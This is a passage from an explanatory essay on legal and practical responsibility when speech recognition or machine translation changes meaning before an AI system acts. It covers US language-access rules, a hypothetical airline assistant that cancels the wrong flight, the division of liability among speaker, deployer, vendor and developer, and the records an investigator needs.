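- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A leaflet on how to take a medicine would meet at least one of these conditions, while a cafeteria menu probably wouldn't. The duty falls on the hospital, clinic or insurer, not on the company that made the translation software.

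In a 2024 letter to providers, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services allows some flexibility in emergencies. An ambulance crew with no other language help may use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. When the rule doesn't require review, the provider should warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

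The letter defines machine translation as "text based", so the review requirement fits documents better than conversation. For speech, the rule requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter, which the letter defines as a person. It is less clear what a hospital should do when a chatbot translates a patient's typed symptoms into English before a language model reads them. Those symptoms may well be critical to the patient's care, but a human translator can't review each message before the chatbot replies. The hospital may have to send such conversations to bilingual staff. The requirement doesn't cover an automated medical scribe that wrongly transcribes an English-speaking patient, because the scribe doesn't translate.

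The review requirement was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but those parts concerned gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. Section 1557 also remains in effect despite President Trump's March 2025 executive order on English, according to KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*.

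Federal policy has otherwise moved towards more machine translation and weaker enforcement. Family Voices' *DOJ Language Access Guidance* (2025) reports that the Justice Department told federal agencies in July 2025 to use AI and machine translation to cut costs. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) ended liability for unintentional discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law that also covers language access. This left the review requirement in place but may remove another way to challenge poor language services. In May 2026, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026) had listed overreliance on machine translation as a recurring problem.

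### Speaker, deployer, vendor or developer

Suppose a traveller tells an airline's phone assistant, "Do not cancel the 9 am flight". The speech recognizer drops the "not", the language model cancels the flight, and a new ticket costs $400. The traveller, the airline that deployed the assistant, the vendor of the recognizer, or the developer of the language model might have to pay for it. Wang writes that accountability for harm from machine translation is "not specified" and that the companies behind the tools rely on disclaimers.

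The case for holding the speaker responsible is that only the traveller knows what they asked for, and they could have listened to the assistant's reply. Making the traveller pay would also discourage people from inventing a recognition error after changing their minds. But this works only if the assistant replied clearly and in time to stop the cancellation. It would also be hardest on people with aphasia, strong accents or little English, because software changes their words most often. Some speakers don't mean to address the device at all, as with the family in the Echo incident.

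The **deployer**, here the airline, chose the recognizer and decided that the assistant could cancel flights without asking. It can add a confirmation step, let customers undo a cancellation, and spread the cost of occasional errors over all its customers. The Kansas ruling and the Section 1557 rule both put the burden on whoever chose to use the tool. The airline's best objection is that it can't inspect the recognizer, and the vendor may never have told it how often the recognizer drops negations. A small charity that runs a farming service may also lack the money to test for errors or pay for them.

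The preprocessing vendor made the error, can test for such errors, and can supply confidence scores or alternative transcripts. It would have less reason to do so if it bore no responsibility for the error. But no recognizer is free of errors, and the vendor can't know how much harm each one will do, because one customer may use the recognizer to subtitle videos and another to cancel flights. When Context asked Google about asylum cases, a spokesperson said that the company tests Google Translate rigorously and noted that it is free. OpenAI pointed to a policy against using its tools for high-risk government decisions, including asylum. Such a policy may shift blame to an official who ignores it, but it less clearly covers an applicant who translates a statement alone.

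The case for holding the model developer responsible is weaker when a "not" is lost without a trace, because the model followed the text it received and no later model can reliably restore the word. The case is stronger if the text did contain a clue, or if the model failed to follow an instruction to confirm cancellations. It is also stronger for a direct-audio model, because the developer's own model both processes the speech and decides what to do.

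The airline seems the best party to hold responsible first in this example, because it can prevent the most harm at the lowest cost. The traveller would then have one company to claim against, and the airline could recover some of the money from the vendor if their contract allowed it. The answer is less obvious when users set up the system themselves, as with OpenClaw, where the user chose the software, gave it access to the inbox and suffered the loss.

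US law on electronic orders only partly covers the traveller's problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every state has adopted, lets a person cancel the effect of a mistake made while dealing with an automated system if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it.

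This would help someone who typed 30 chairs instead of 13. But it covers an error "made by the individual", and a customer who clearly said "thirteen" made no error. Another part of the same provision covers changes in transmission, but only if the two sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting them. So a court might have to rely on the general law of mistake in contracts. Either way, a confirmation step could matter, because if the assistant asks "Thirty chairs, right?" and waits for an answer, the seller can argue that the customer had a fair chance to correct the number.

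### What an investigator needs

In all of these disputes, someone has to find where the meaning changed. They need the original recording or text, every later version, and the exact input the model received. They can then look for the first version whose meaning differs from the one before it.

| First mismatch | Where the error probably arose |
|---|---|
| What the person meant and what the recording contains | The speaker's own wording |
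| The recording and the transcript | Speech recognition |
| The transcript and the translation or rewrite | Translation or rewriting |
| The full conversation and the summary | Compaction |
| The model's input and its action | The language model |

The log should also include the tool calls, what the assistant told the user, and any confidence scores or alternative transcripts. The airline looks more responsible if the recognizer marked "not" as uncertain and the airline's software discarded that warning, while the vendor has more to account for if the recognizer gave no warning.

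An investigator needs the software versions and settings because running the same words again may not reproduce the error. In the Kansas case, the interpreter's test of Google Translate couldn't prove what the trooper's laptop had displayed months earlier, and the trooper wasn't sure whether he had typed "the car" or "your car". Most of the invented text in the aphasia study no longer appeared after OpenAI updated Whisper. Rewriters and summarizers can also vary from run to run, so the investigator needs the saved output as well as the prompt. An encrypted summary like OpenAI's is little help even if the developer saved it.

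When a model takes in audio directly, the transcript in the log may not show what the model heard. In the documentation for its Realtime API, which developers use to build voice agents, OpenAI explains that the model processes the audio itself while a separate recognizer produces the transcript, and advises developers to treat the transcript as a rough guide. If the log reads "Do not cancel the 9 am flight" and the assistant cancelled it, the model may have misheard the audio or misunderstood a request it heard correctly. If the log reads "Cancel the 9 am flight" and the assistant left the booking alone, the only error may be in the log. An investigator with only the transcript couldn't tell which error occurred in the first case and could wrongly blame the assistant in the second.

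A record of what was said is more reliable than memory. In *State v. Arce* (2025), an Ohio Court of Appeals case that involved no translation software, an officer testified that she had asked a Spanish-speaking driver whether he minded a search. Under cross-examination, she accepted that she had actually said "you're okay with us looking in the vehicle", which the court thought he could have taken as an order. The court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence.

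A full record can also mislead. *United States v. Hernandez-Ledezma*, a Texas case, concerned a 2025 interview in which one officer interpreted for another. The court warned that a bilingual transcript of three people talking probably exaggerates how confused they were. It still found that the transcript contained a clear request for a lawyer, which the officers had failed to honour. A transcript can also influence what people hear in a recording, so an investigator should listen to the recording before reading the transcript.

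Keeping recordings is a privacy risk, because they may contain medical details or the voices of other people in the room. An airline could delete most of them after a few weeks and keep those that led to a payment or cancellation until the customer can no longer dispute it.
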